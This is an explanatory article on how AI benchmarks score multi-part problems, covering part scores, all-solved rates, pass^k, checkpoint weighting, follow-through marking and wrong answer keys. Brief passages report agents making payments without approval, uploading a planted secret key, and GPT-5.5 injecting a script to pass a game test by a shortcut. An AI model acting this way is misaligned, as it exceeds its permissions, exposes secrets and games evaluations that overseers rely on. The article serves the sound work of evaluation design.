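# Scoring partially correct solutions to multi-part problems in the evaluation of AI reasoning

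## Multi-part problems and the two ways to score them

Many tests of AI systems use problems with several parts. A physics question may ask for a force, then an acceleration, then a time of fall. An office task may ask the system to find an invoice, correct it and write to the customer. Systems often get some parts right and others wrong, so whoever runs the test has to decide how to score such attempts. They can give credit only when every part is right, or give some credit for each correct part. Benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare AI systems, use both methods, which can give the same system very different scores.

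Suppose a test has ten problems of four parts each. System A gets all four parts right in seven problems and none right in the other three. System B gets three parts right in eight problems and two parts right in the other two.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with 4 parts right | 7 | 0 |
| Problems with 3 parts right | 0 | 8 |
| Problems with 2 parts right | 0 | 2 |
| Problems with no part right | 3 | 0 |
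| Parts right in all | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Part score | 70% | 70% |
| All-solved rate | 70% | 0% |

A *problem* here is one complete task in the test, and a *part* is a piece of it that gets its own mark. The *all-solved rate* is the share of problems in which every part is right. The *part score* is the share of parts solved in each problem, averaged over problems. A problem is *partially solved* when at least one part is right and at least one is wrong or missing, which is true of all ten problems for B and of none for A. With N problems, where problem i has nᵢ parts and the system gets kᵢ of them right:

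part score = (1/N) × Σ kᵢ/nᵢ

all-solved rate = (1/N) × (number of problems with kᵢ = nᵢ)

A fully solved problem adds the same amount to both scores, and a partially solved one adds only to the part score. So the part score can never be the lower of the two, and the gap between them is exactly the credit that comes from partially solved problems. (Because every problem in the example has four parts, simply counting parts across the whole test gives 70% as well. Where problems differ in length, such a count gives long problems more weight.)

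Real results mostly fall between A and B. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five language models 63 problems that ask for derivations of published results in theoretical physics, most of them in four parts. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a part score of 88.33% and an all-solved rate of 68.25%. Of the 315 responses from all five models, 182 were complete, 130 were partially solved and only three had nothing right. Of the 133 incomplete responses, 78 missed just one part, so on this test models that fail tend to fail the way B does. The order of the models can also depend on which score is used. Qwen3.7-Max has a higher part score than GLM-5.2 (84.30% to 82.25%) but fully solves 33 problems to GLM-5.2's 34, though a difference of one problem is too small to rank the two by.

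Banking tasks gave a more mixed picture. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four models as agents, systems that act through software tools, and gave each attempt a reward between 0 and 1. On tasks where the user gives one assignment and then says nothing more, Claude Opus 5.5 earned the full reward in 84 of 200 attempts, a partial reward in only 4 and zero in 112. Gemini 4 Argon had 77 full, 28 partial and 95 zero. Gemini therefore leads on mean reward (0.513 against 0.438) and trails on full passes (38.5% against 42.0%), though with only 25 tasks the uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures. Opus looks much like System A here, but partly because failing a mandatory requirement sets the reward to zero, so an attempt with a zero may still have had several things right.

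The closest match to System B comes from *StudyBench*, a physics benchmark by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026). Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model of modest size, had eight attempts at each of 90 olympiad problems. It solved none of them whole but solved 56.43% of their 280 parts. The whole-problem score is zero by construction, because Chen and colleagues kept only olympiad problems that this model had failed to solve whole in eight attempts. The solved parts may also come from different attempts, because a part counted if any of the eight attempts got it right, while a whole problem had to be solved within a single attempt. After the model was trained on raw textbook passages with a method called Bonito, its whole-problem score rose to 4.44% and its part score fell to 35.00%. Some of that rise may be an artefact of the selection, because the score could not have fallen below zero. Still, the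 two scores taken separately would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the training helped.

### Sub-questions and steps

In the running example, the parts are sub-questions (a) to (d), which the problem states explicitly and the solver answers one by one. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test built on school examinations, uses this format. It instructs the grading model to judge each sub-question independently and output how many are correct, so the output for a three-part question with two right answers is 2.

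Other tests ask a single question and mark the steps inside the solution. For calculation and short-answer problems in *PhysAlign* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), human experts award points for key conclusions or formulas in the worked solution, then divide the total by the maximum for that problem. A solver who writes one long solution may not know what the marker will look for, as they would when answering parts (a) to (d), and may reach the right answer by a route that skips a step on the marker's list.

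It also matters to the reader of the score. GPT-6 Astra gets 71.72% for problem-solving on PhysAlign, under a label that abbreviates "solving accuracy", and it would be natural to take this as the share of problems solved. Liang and colleagues warn that it is average credit, with no claim that the solutions behind it are entirely correct. (Multiple-choice and fill-in questions in the same average still score all or nothing.)

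Parts can also be conditions on a finished piece of work, such as tests that a program must pass, instructions that a text must follow, or, for an agent, a file that must exist with the right contents.

### Every part once, or every time

The all-solved rate describes one attempt at each problem, so it doesn't measure reliability across attempts. If System A took the test again and solved seven problems whole again, they might not be the same seven. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k to measure this reliability. It is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a system succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of k-sized groups of trials in which every trial succeeded, C(c,k)/C(n,k). With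 six successes in eight trials, both trials succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 54%.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time. This assumes that every task has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, so the decline can be much slower. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs, and its pass^k was 54% for three runs and 44% for eight. If every task had an independent 69% chance of success on each run, the figure for eight runs would have been about 5%. The model evidently passes some tasks nearly every time and keeps failing others.

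Two systems with similar single-attempt pass rates can differ greatly in how many tasks they pass on every attempt. In the banking tests, Gemini 4 Argon passed 19 of the 25 single-turn tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, whose single-attempt rate was only 3.5 points higher, passed six tasks on all eight.

A benchmark can require every part of a problem to be correct on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which sets analytical tasks with several stages, counts a task towards pass^3 only if every decision is correct on all three attempts. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents scored zero by this measure.

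### Partial credit before 2024

Partial credit is much older than machine benchmarks. *In Engineering Classes, How to Assign Partial Credit*, by Lorkowski, Kreinovich and Kosheleva, describes the usual school practice: a student who gets k of a solution's n steps right receives k/n of the credit. This lets learners who have not yet mastered the subject see their progress, but the three authors find it troubling for final-year engineers. In their example, which is close to Systems A and B, a student who completes nine of the ten steps in each of ten problems solves none of them but gets 90 points out of 100, the same score as a student who solves nine problems and never starts the tenth. They propose a less generous formula, one of several alternatives to k/n.

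The reading benchmark MultiRC came to be reported with both scores. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) presented it as a set of short paragraphs with questions and about 5.4 answer options per question. Any number of options may be right, and the system has to judge each one independently. One question on the University of Pennsylvania's *MultiRC* page asks what human children learn by playing games and sports and offers eleven options, from following rules to how to hunt. The paper reported only lenient figures, two versions of the F1 score. F1 combines the share of ticked options that are right with the share of right options that the system ticked. It is similar to the part score but gives no direct credit for leaving a wrong option unticked.

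*SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of eight language tasks, included MultiRC a year later and added a strict score. Alongside F1 over all options, it reported exact match, the share of questions with every option labeled correctly. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 70.0 on F1 and 24.0 on exact match. Humans scored an estimated 81.8 and 51.9 on a subset of the test questions, so people also score much lower under the strict measure. A baseline that always predicts the most frequent label scored 61.1 and 0.3. SuperGLUE then averaged the lenient and strict scores into a single task score, which was 47 for BERT.

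In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 coding problems and checked each program by running it on test cases, about 21 per problem in the test set. They reported a "test case average", which is the average share of cases passed, and a "strict accuracy", which requires a program to pass every case. GPT-Neo, the best model they tested, scored 10.15% on the first and 1.12% on the second. The parts in APPS are all tests of one program, so a single bug can make it fail many of them, and a program that always prints YES may pass a few. Two months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which reported on the programming model Codex, used only strict accuracy on the same problems.

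Instruction-following got its pair of scores from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their 541 prompts carry instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions and satisfied every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts; for PaLM 2 S the figures were 55.76% and 43.07%. These gaps are far narrower than BERT's 46 points on MultiRC. One likely reason is that the prompts started with only one to three instructions each, and nobody can partially solve a prompt with one instruction. (Zhou and colleagues also use the words "strict" and "loose", but for how literally the checker reads a response, which is a different matter.)

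### Who needs which score

A developer mostly wants to know whether the latest change helped. Anthropic advises teams to build capability tests that start at a low pass rate, which leaves room for improvement. If the all-solved rate is zero, the part score may be the only one that changes (pass-or-fail scoring also discards statistical information). A buyer pays for finished work, and the value of unfinished work depends on who can finish it. Lorkowski and colleagues argue that k/n suits a large firm, whose own specialists can supply the missing steps. A small firm must bring in a consultant whether one step is missing or nine, so they argue that an almost complete solution is worth nothing to it. Unfinished work is fairly common. Of 574 single-turn banking attempts in which an agent reached an acceptable main decision, Rupawalla found that 173 left required actions incomplete. A safety evaluator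 may need both scores. An all-solved rate of 0% gives little reassurance that a model can't carry out a dangerous task if the model, like System B, usually misses only one part. But when the question is whether an agent stays within its permissions, one breach can do the damage however many other conditions the agent met. In the banking tests, 41 attempts made payments without approval or in an amount that differed from the approved one, and all 41 scored zero.

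## Dividing a problem into parts that can be marked

The same solution can receive very different part scores depending on where the test designer divides the problem and how the parts depend on each other. The all-solved rate is less sensitive to these choices, because a fully correct solution solves every part under any division, as long as the parts add up to the same complete answer.

### Independent parts, chains and graphs

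If the four parts of a problem are unrelated questions about one passage of text, a system can get any combination of them right. This allows 16 patterns, and a count of three correct parts means three separate successes.

Now suppose the problem concerns a falling object. Part (a) asks for the force on it, (b) for its acceleration, (c) for the time it takes to land and (d) for its speed on landing, and each answer uses the one before. If a wrong answer makes every later answer wrong, only five patterns of right and wrong answers are possible, and the number of correct parts shows how far the solution got before its first mistake. A system that got only one part right may have made one mistake in (b) and then worked (c) and (d) correctly from the wrong value, which follow-through marking would credit. System B got three parts right in eight of its ten problems, so its mistakes are scattered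 among the parts if the parts are independent, but all eight are in the last part if the parts form chains.

Many tasks branch. An agent may have to find a customer's record (a) before it can correct an invoice (b) or update an address (c), and it may have to finish both b and c before it can write to the customer (d). These dependencies allow six patterns of completed steps. A count of two means that the agent found the record and completed either b or c, but it doesn't show which.

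Some marking schemes score steps that depend on one another as if they were independent. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 original reasoning problems, includes a maze in which the solver has to list the decisions at five junctions: right, left, right, right, right. There is one criterion for each decision and a sixth for giving them as a numbered list. A solver who writes "turn right" five times in a numbered list meets five of the six criteria, even though anyone following those directions would leave the correct route at the second junction.

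*WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *phantom credit* for marks that a part earns while something it depends on is unsolved. Each of its 300 tasks combines several related changes from the history of a software project, and a graph records which changes build on which. To remove phantom credit, each part gets the share of its own tests that pass, capped at the lowest credit among its direct prerequisites. The task's score is the average over parts. If part (a) passes half its tests and part (b), which depends on (a), passes all of its own, both get one half. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the plain share of tests passed averaged 10.5 points higher than this capped score. With randomly shuffled graphs, the gap fell below 2 points, so the structure of the graph evidently matters.

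The cap may also remove credit that the system deserves. If the later changes couldn't work without the earlier ones, their tests would rarely pass before the earlier changes were working, and there would be little undeserved credit to remove. Li and colleagues infer the links from overlapping edits and from the order in which developers merged them. When they checked the method's 50 top-ranked links against expert labels, only 38% were real dependencies. A cap based on a false link takes away marks that the system earned.

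Capping is easier to defend when the prerequisites are part of the task's definition. In *γ-Scape* (2026), a test world for mobile embodied agents, an operation earns credit only if its prerequisites earned credit at an earlier observation, so a single observation can't count for several successive steps.

### Carrying results forward or supplying them

In a chain, the designer also has to decide what the system works from when it reaches (b). The test can let it carry its own answer to (a) forward, right or wrong, or supply the correct one. (The same choice arises in SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems whose later steps use the earlier ones.) *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) defines what each set-up measures. *Local correctness*, pₜ, is the probability that step t is right when everything before it is right. *Global correctness*, gₜ, is the probability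 that it is right in the system's own run, where earlier mistakes may have spoiled its inputs. The loss from inherited errors is then

Lₜ = 1 − gₜ/pₜ

Suppose a problem has four parts, each depending on the one before, and a system gets each part right 90% of the time from correct inputs and never from wrong ones. If the test supplies the correct earlier results, the system's part score is 90%. If the system has to use its own results, it gets (a) right 90% of the time, (b) 81%, (c) 73% and (d) 66%. Its part score is then 77%, and its score on (d) is 27% lower than with supplied results. The all-solved rate is 66% either way, if success at one part doesn't change the chances at the next, because a run with every part right has had correct inputs throughout. Supplying correct results therefore mainly affects the part score.

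Giving a system the correct answers to earlier parts shows which parts it can do, because a later part is tested fairly even if the system got an earlier one wrong. Having the system continue from its own answers shows what a user would receive. Supplying correct answers takes more work when testing agents, since the designer has to put files, accounts and messages into the state that a correct earlier part would have left. A supplied answer can also make the next part too easy if it reveals a method the system had not found.

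*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same competition-level chemistry problems in three set-ups, all marked the same way. The models saw the whole problem at once, one sub-question at a time with their own earlier answers in view, or one sub-question at a time with the correct preceding result supplied. GPT-5.6-Sol, working from images, earned 23.2%, 28.8% and 30.4% of the points respectively. Averaged over all 25 runs, asking the sub-questions one by one raised the score by 3.7 points, and replacing the model's own results with correct ones raised it by another 1.6. The second gain is small for problems whose parts build on one another, but the comparison isn't clean, because a model given the correct result no longer sees its own earlier answers.

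### How the division sets the weights

When every part earns equal credit, the weight of a piece of work depends on how many parts the designer divides it into. Suppose an office task consists of some easy set-up and one hard correction to an invoice, and a system completes only the set-up. If the set-up is one part and the correction another, the system earns 50%. If the designer divides the same set-up into four parts (open the mailbox, find the message, download the invoice, open it), the system earns 80% for the same work, because it has completed four of the five parts.

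The usual advice on writing parts doesn't prevent this. Patel and colleagues ask for criteria that each test one fact, don't overlap and together cover the whole ideal answer, preferably between 5 and 20 of them. These rules are sensible, since a list with both "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob" would give credit twice for one fact. But splitting a criterion also shifts weight. One of their examples turns a single criterion about the god Ares into two, one for his name and one for his parents, so the same information counts as two criteria instead of one. In a river-crossing puzzle from the benchmark, two of the four criteria are for ruling out one and two crossings, another is for demonstrating a solution in three, and the last is for concluding that the answer is three. A correct answer with no working would earn about a quarter of the credit.

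Designers can set the weights by hand before any system takes the test. *PACE* (2026), which scores mathematical proofs by AI agents, gives each task 6 to 17 checkpoints with whole-number weights that sum to 100, so adding a checkpoint means reducing the weight of others. *γ-Scape* also fixes its weights in advance and gives purely technical steps a weight of zero. Fixing the weights early keeps designers from adjusting them after seeing the results, but the weights still reflect the designers' opinion of what matters.

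Grouping criteria deals with the cutting problem more directly. *Interlock* (2026), which scores long agent tasks, averages the criteria within each group and then gives each group a weight. If the set-up and the correction are two groups with equal weight, each counts for half the score, whether it contains one criterion or forty. A designer who wants the finished result to dominate the score can give it 80% and leave 20% for everything before it. *Interlock* also labels some criteria as essential, and a group scores zero if the agent misses any essential criterion in it.

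It also helps to choose parts of similar difficulty, or to correct for the differences afterwards. *InfraBench* (2026), a test for agents that manage computing infrastructure, weights each check by (1 − p) + 0.1, where p is the share of attempts that pass it. If 95% of attempts pass each set-up step and 10% pass the correction, the weights are 0.15 and 1.0. The system that completes only the set-up then earns 13% under the two-part division and 37.5% under the five-part one, so weighting reduces the effect of the division but doesn't remove it. The weights also depend on which systems were tested, so *InfraBench* computes them once and freezes them. A faulty check that no attempt can pass gets the maximum weight of 1.1, so the heaviest checks are worth reviewing by hand.

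### Checkpoints for agents

For an agent, a part is usually a *checkpoint*, a condition that a program or a judge can check in the agent's work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) shows how much effort goes into writing them. It has 108 tasks, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. The agent works on a desktop computer with working copies of services such as e-mail and banking, and a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. After the agent finishes, the evaluator compares the final state of the files and services with all the checkpoints, so the order of the agent's actions doesn't matter.

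In one task, the user wants to claim back the cost of a conference trip. The agent has to read the account codes in a policy document, match receipts in the mailbox with charges at the bank, find the employee number in an old report, attach supporting documents and submit the claim. One agent submitted a claim after nearly 500 steps and scored 0.76. It lost the rest over per-diem locations and a few missing images. Only a score of 1.00 counts as completion, so this run counts as a failure in the all-solved rate. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions per turn, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

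Programs check most of the conditions. A language model checks those that a program can't, such as whether an e-mail suits its context, by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. Its judgments account for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any one task. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human labels on 98.5% of decisions about states from 20 tasks.

Before release, two people worked through each task and reviewed whether its weights were balanced, and several strong agents attempted it to expose gaps in the checks. The reviews looked for good work that the checks would reject and for loopholes, such as a check on waypoints alone, which would accept a driving route when the user wanted to walk. Mistaken rejections matter a great deal for the all-solved rate, because a single one among 27 checkpoints makes a completed task count as a failure. The reviews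 missed at least one such case, a visa application task in which Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate fell $6,000 short, asked the user for a new one and submitted the application. It lost marks because of a fault in how the evaluator standardized answers.

An agent loses no marks for violating a condition that the designer left off the list. In another *OSWORLD 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a project with a planted secret key still in the code and scored 1.0. Only a separate safety check, outside the main score, detected the leak. Conversely, an agent could earn marks without doing anything if a condition already holds before it starts. *Interlock* therefore judges every criterion at the start as well as at the end, and drops any that requires a change but was already satisfied at the start.

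### Checklists that a model writes

Writing parts by hand is slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that each problem takes about 11 person-hours, including its marking criteria and review. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had a language model write the checklists instead. The model was given each task's instructions and its official pass-or-fail tests, but no attempts and no reference solution. Every item had to quote the instructions word for word, and a program rejected items whose quotation did not appear there. This produced 713 items for 87 tasks, which the researchers froze before scoring any run. A second model then read the log of each run and marked every item yes or no, or abstain if the log held too little evidence. The score is the number of items marked yes divided by the number marked yes or no.

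The researchers first tested whether these scores separate runs that passed the official tests from runs that failed. A randomly chosen passing run outscored a randomly chosen failing one 68.9% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 61.9% when the same judge model gave each run a single overall mark. A paired comparison on identical runs found an advantage of 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 11.8, so the difference could be due to chance. Using the same five questions for every task did no better than the overall mark, which suggests that tailoring the list to the task helps.

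When people compared runs at the same task, the checklist agreed with their preference 73.0% of the time and the overall mark 61.3%, though the sample was only 96 runs from 12 tasks. For items the judge had marked yes, Qin and colleagues also replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value. The judge withdrew its yes in 78.1% of cases but kept it in the rest.

A checklist built from the instructions can't reward what the instructions leave out. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the researchers paired one successful run with one failed run at each task. In 58 of the 74 pairs that could be compared, both runs got the same checklist score. In one pair, both runs met all three checklist items, and only the official tests showed which one had succeeded.

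### Unforeseen routes and parts never reached

Any list of parts assumes some way of solving the problem, and a good solver may find another. Designers can allow for the alternatives they know of. The criterion for the three-crossing solution in the river puzzle accepts two different first moves, and *PACE* registers alternative derivations that earn the same credit. For routes that nobody foresaw, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives "make-good" credit in tasks that depend on a final deliverable. If the final file is correct, the checkpoint for reading the inputs counts as passed, even when the log lacks the keyword that would show it. Without such a rule, a correct result reached by a new route would get only partial credit.

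A correct result may also come from a shortcut. One *OSWORLD 2.0* task has the agent play a browser game to test how it handles a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. Whether this deserves full marks depends on whether the designer cared about the game score or the skill of playing. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore adds a second record beside the score, showing for each kind of difficulty in a task whether the agent handled it, reached it and failed because of it, or never really faced it. It recorded the game run as "untested".

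Ordinary parts need a similar record. Suppose a problem has four equally weighted parts, and a system gets (a) right, fails (b) and stops. If (b), (c) and (d) are all listed as failures, readers can't tell that the run contains no evidence about (c) and (d). But leaving those two out of the calculation would be worse, because the score would rise from 25% to 50%, and a system that did (a) and then stopped would get 100%. *SaaSBench* (2026), which sets agents to build business software, gives a part zero if the test had to skip it because a prerequisite failed, and keeps it in the denominator. If a part went unmarked because the judge model was unavailable, *SaaSBench* removes it from both numerator and denominator, so the outage doesn't lower the agent's score.

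Abstentions are harder to score, since the agent may have done the work without leaving evidence of it. Qin and colleagues leave them out of the denominator. Counting them as failures would have widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445, but they kept their rule because missing evidence does not show that the agent failed. They also report the share of items that the judge could decide. A run with two items marked yes and six undecided scores 100%, so readers need this share to see that the judge decided only a quarter of the items.

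## Marking parts that have a checkable answer

Once a designer has divided a problem into parts, each part must be marked right or wrong. If a part ends in a number, a formula, a choice from a list or a working program, a computer can mark it by checking the answer against an *answer key*, the set of reference answers or tests for the parts. Proofs and other prose need a human or model grader. Automatic marking may accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

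### Comparing an answer with the key

Exact match suits multiple-choice letters, whole numbers and names from a fixed list. Finding the answer in the response is harder. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists its search rules for multiple-choice questions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model has to end with a line such as "Answer: A". If the program can't find that line, it tries eight looser patterns, such as a letter in a box or the words "answer is B". It always takes the last match, because a model may correct itself. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), advice for teachers from an English examination board, has a stricter rule for competing answers. An examiner who finds two opposing methods and no final answer marks both and awards the lower mark. A benchmark needs a rule for competing answers, or a solver could list two values and get credit if either is right.

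Numbers usually need a tolerance, because correct calculations round differently. A common rule accepts an answer x if

|x − k| ≤ a + r × |k|

where k is the value in the key, a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. One AQA scheme accepts any angle from 27.9 to 28.4 degrees where the unrounded value is about 28.07. The right width depends on what the part tests. If the key is 9.81 and the tolerance is 2%, a solver who answers 10 gets the mark, which is fine for a rough estimate but not for a precise measurement.

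Formulas need a test of symbolic equivalence, since (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are the same answer. A computer algebra program can subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. For a set of competition problems, Artificial Analysis used such a program with a language model as backup, and gave the model example rulings. In these examples, "72 degrees" matches 72, but 3245/5 doesn't match its equal, 649, because the model should make only trivial simplifications. Examination boards differ on whether form matters. AQA accepts any equivalent expression unless the question asks for a particular one, while SQA's *2024 Mathematics Higher* (2024), the marking instructions for a Scottish school examination, requires candidates to reduce 15/12 to 5/4. If the form matters, the prompt should specify it and the program should check it separately.

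The answer key for code is a set of software tests, and weak tests let wrong programs pass. Correct programs can also fail for reasons unrelated to their logic, such as a missing library or a short time limit. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised its SciCode time limit from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs were failing.

### Extracting named values

A long solution may contain several required values among many others. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CFE-Bench, a benchmark of university problems in which experts annotated each required value with a name, a type and a description. One problem asks how close a heavy block gets to a wall while a light puck bounces between the two. The annotation names the variable x, gives its type as "formula", describes it as the minimum distance between block and wall, and records the correct value,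 L√(m/M). A judge model uses the name, type and description to extract the response's value for x, then compares it with the correct value. The response counts as correct only if every annotated variable is right.

Domain experts labeled Gemini 3 Flash's responses to 305 text-only questions as correct or incorrect. To test this method, Gao and colleagues compared these labels with the same judge model's verdicts under three set-ups. The last two columns give average numbers of responses.

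| What the judge compares | Agreement with experts | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with reference values | 98.0% | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| Whole response with reference values | 96.7% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole response with whole reference solution | 89.7% | 20.5 | 11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest three reasons why the longest comparison misleads the judge. A solution with many correct intermediate statements can look right even though its final value is wrong. When comparing two long texts, the judge may match them on similar wording, or treat the reference's final answer as the response's intended one. A fluent explanation also makes a small algebraic slip easier to miss. Both long texts seem to contribute to the false acceptances. Replacing the reference solution with a short list of values removes 12 of them, as the middle row of the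 table shows, and extracting the response's values removes about seven more.

Extraction led the judge to reject about three more correct responses than it did when reading them whole. Overall, extraction would make this model's score about one point too low, while comparing whole texts would make it about three points too high. The experts labeled whole responses from a single model, so these figures don't show how accurately the judge marks each variable.

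### Follow-through marking

Suppose two ropes each pull a 5 kg cart with a force of 10 newtons. Part (a) asks for the total force, (b) for the acceleration and (c) for the speed after three seconds from rest. A solver forgets the second rope, so the answer to (a) is half the correct value, and then works (b) and (c) correctly from that answer.

| Part | Key | Solver's answer | Strict mark | Expected from the solver's previous answer | Mark with follow-through |
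|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Force | 20 N | 10 N | 0 | | 0 |
| (b) Acceleration | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 0 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 1 |
| (c) Speed | 12 m/s | 6 m/s | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 |
| Total | | | 0 of 3 | | 2 of 3 |

*Follow-through marking* gives credit for a part that the solver works out correctly from an earlier wrong result. AQA defines follow-through marks as "Marks awarded for correct working following a mistake in an earlier step", and adds that a student who loses marks in part (a) can still get full marks in part (b). The problem still counts as unsolved, so follow-through marking raises the part score but not the all-solved rate.

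Boards attach conditions to the rule. An International Baccalaureate scheme, reproduced in Exam Papers Practice's *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 HL markscheme*, usually requires the student to show working. It drops this requirement when all the marks in the later part are for the answer, as they usually are when a program compares only values. SQA tells markers to mark everything after an error, but to award marks only if the remaining work is about as difficult as the intended work. For example, a candidate who miscopies a quadratic equation as a linear one hasn't shown that they can solve quadratics. SQA also normally withholds the last mark of a "Show that" question after an earlier error. Because the question states the result, a candidate who reaches it from a wrong value has probably made a second mistake or adjusted the working to fit.

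A program can apply follow-through if the designer writes each later answer as a function of the earlier ones. For the cart, b = a/5 and c = 3b. The program takes the solver's value for (a), calculates what (b) should be from that value, and compares the result with the solver's (b). *Authoring quick start 7*, a guide to STACK, a mathematics testing system built on computer algebra, does this with a whole expression. Students differentiate x³ − 2x² + x, evaluate the derivative at x = 2 and find the tangent line. The derivative is 3x² − 4x + 1, and its value at 2 is 5. If a student omits the final 1 and writes 3x² − 4x, the program substitutes 2 into that expression, gets 4, and accepts 4 as the correct answer to the second step. The teacher decides how many marks that step earns.

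In that STACK example, a student with a wrong derivative who writes 5 gets nothing for the second part, because 5 doesn't follow from the first answer. *Adaptive marking based on answers to other question parts* (2015) introduced the feature in Numbas, another online testing system, where the question's author decides whether to accept the original correct answer as well. Accepting both seems fairer for language models, because a model may correct its mistake halfway through a solution and use the right value from then on without going back to change part (a).

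The method needs a formula or program that gives the later answer for any earlier one. Some earlier answers make the later parts trivial; for example, if the solver answers 0 newtons in (a), the follow-through answer to both (b) and (c) is 0. A program can't assess difficulty as an SQA marker does, but the designer can exclude zero and other values that leave nothing to work out. Numbas can't distinguish between kinds of error, so a student loses the same mark for dropping a sign as for using the wrong formula.

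Follow-through gives some of the information a designer could get by supplying correct earlier results, as *ChemArgus* did, but it needs only one run and leaves the system's task unchanged.

### What wrong keys do to the two scores

Answer keys contain mistakes, and all-or-nothing scoring multiplies them. Suppose a test has ten parts per problem, 5% of the keys are wrong, and the wrong keys fall at random. A perfect system fails every part with a wrong key, so its part score is 95%. It gets credit for a whole problem only if all ten keys are right, which happens with probability

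0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The all-solved rate of a perfect system is therefore about 60%. It would be 81% with four parts per problem and 25% with 27 parts.

The all-solved rate also depends on how the wrong keys are distributed. If they all fall in the same few problems, they affect 5% of the problems, and the perfect system scores 95% on both measures. If no problem has more than one, they affect half the problems, and the all-solved rate falls to 50%. The error rate of the keys is therefore not enough to correct an all-solved rate.

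Wrong keys also make good and bad systems look more alike. Rejecting a correct answer lowers the all-solved rate only when the system has solved every other part of the problem, which strong systems do more often. If wrong keys are equally common in the problems each system can solve, a system that truly solves 10% of problems will score 6%, and one that solves all of them will score 60%, so a real difference of 90 points shrinks to 54. To keep a perfect system's all-solved rate at 95% with ten parts per problem, no more than about 0.5% of the keys can be wrong.

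### SciCode and its audit

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 programming problems, divided into 338 parts, that scientists adapted from their own research scripts. Of these problems, 65 form the test set. For each part, the model receives a description and a function header and has to write the function in Python. Numerical tests compare the function's outputs with those of the reference code. Other tests check whether the results are scientifically correct, for example whether the code reproduces the known temperature at which a simple model of a magnet changes phase. At least two scientists from the same field checked every problem, and a scientist from another field looked for missing information. The scientists also used GPT-4's attempts at the parts to find ambiguities and weak tests.

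A problem counts as solved only if all its parts are right and the combined program works. In the standard set-up, models worked from their own earlier functions and had no background text from the scientists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in this set-up, solving 26.0% of parts and 4.6% of problems. Llama 3 70B solved 14.6% of parts and no whole problem.

By mid-2026 the scores had stopped rising. On the public leaderboard the strongest models all solved around 60% of parts, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 56%. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the benchmark itself was at fault. They checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. One defect was a problem with no unique answer, which they dropped. Of the other 262, 192 could cause the tests to reject a correct solution, and these affected 155 of the 287 remaining parts and 58 of the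 64 remaining problems.

The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was a prompt that didn't specify a convention the answer key required. In one problem, the last column of a matrix factorization could validly have either sign, but the key accepted only one. The reference material also contained 33 errors of method, sign or symmetry, such as a −2 that should have been +2. Another 22 defects made a mark depend on random numbers. For instance, a simulation of helium had to reproduce one particular random sequence, while the corrected test requires only a mean energy close to the known value. Some tolerances were so tight that every correct program would fail because of ordinary rounding.

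Some correct solutions passed despite these defects. Otherwise, no model could have passed more than 46% of the parts or six of the 64 problems, but 11 of the 12 models that Hu and colleagues tested exceeded both figures. Where a prompt leaves a convention open, a model passes if it happens to choose the convention used in the answer key.

Hu and colleagues ran the twelve models on the original and corrected versions, this time with the scientists' background text. The table shows results for six of the models.

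| Model | Parts, original | Parts, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
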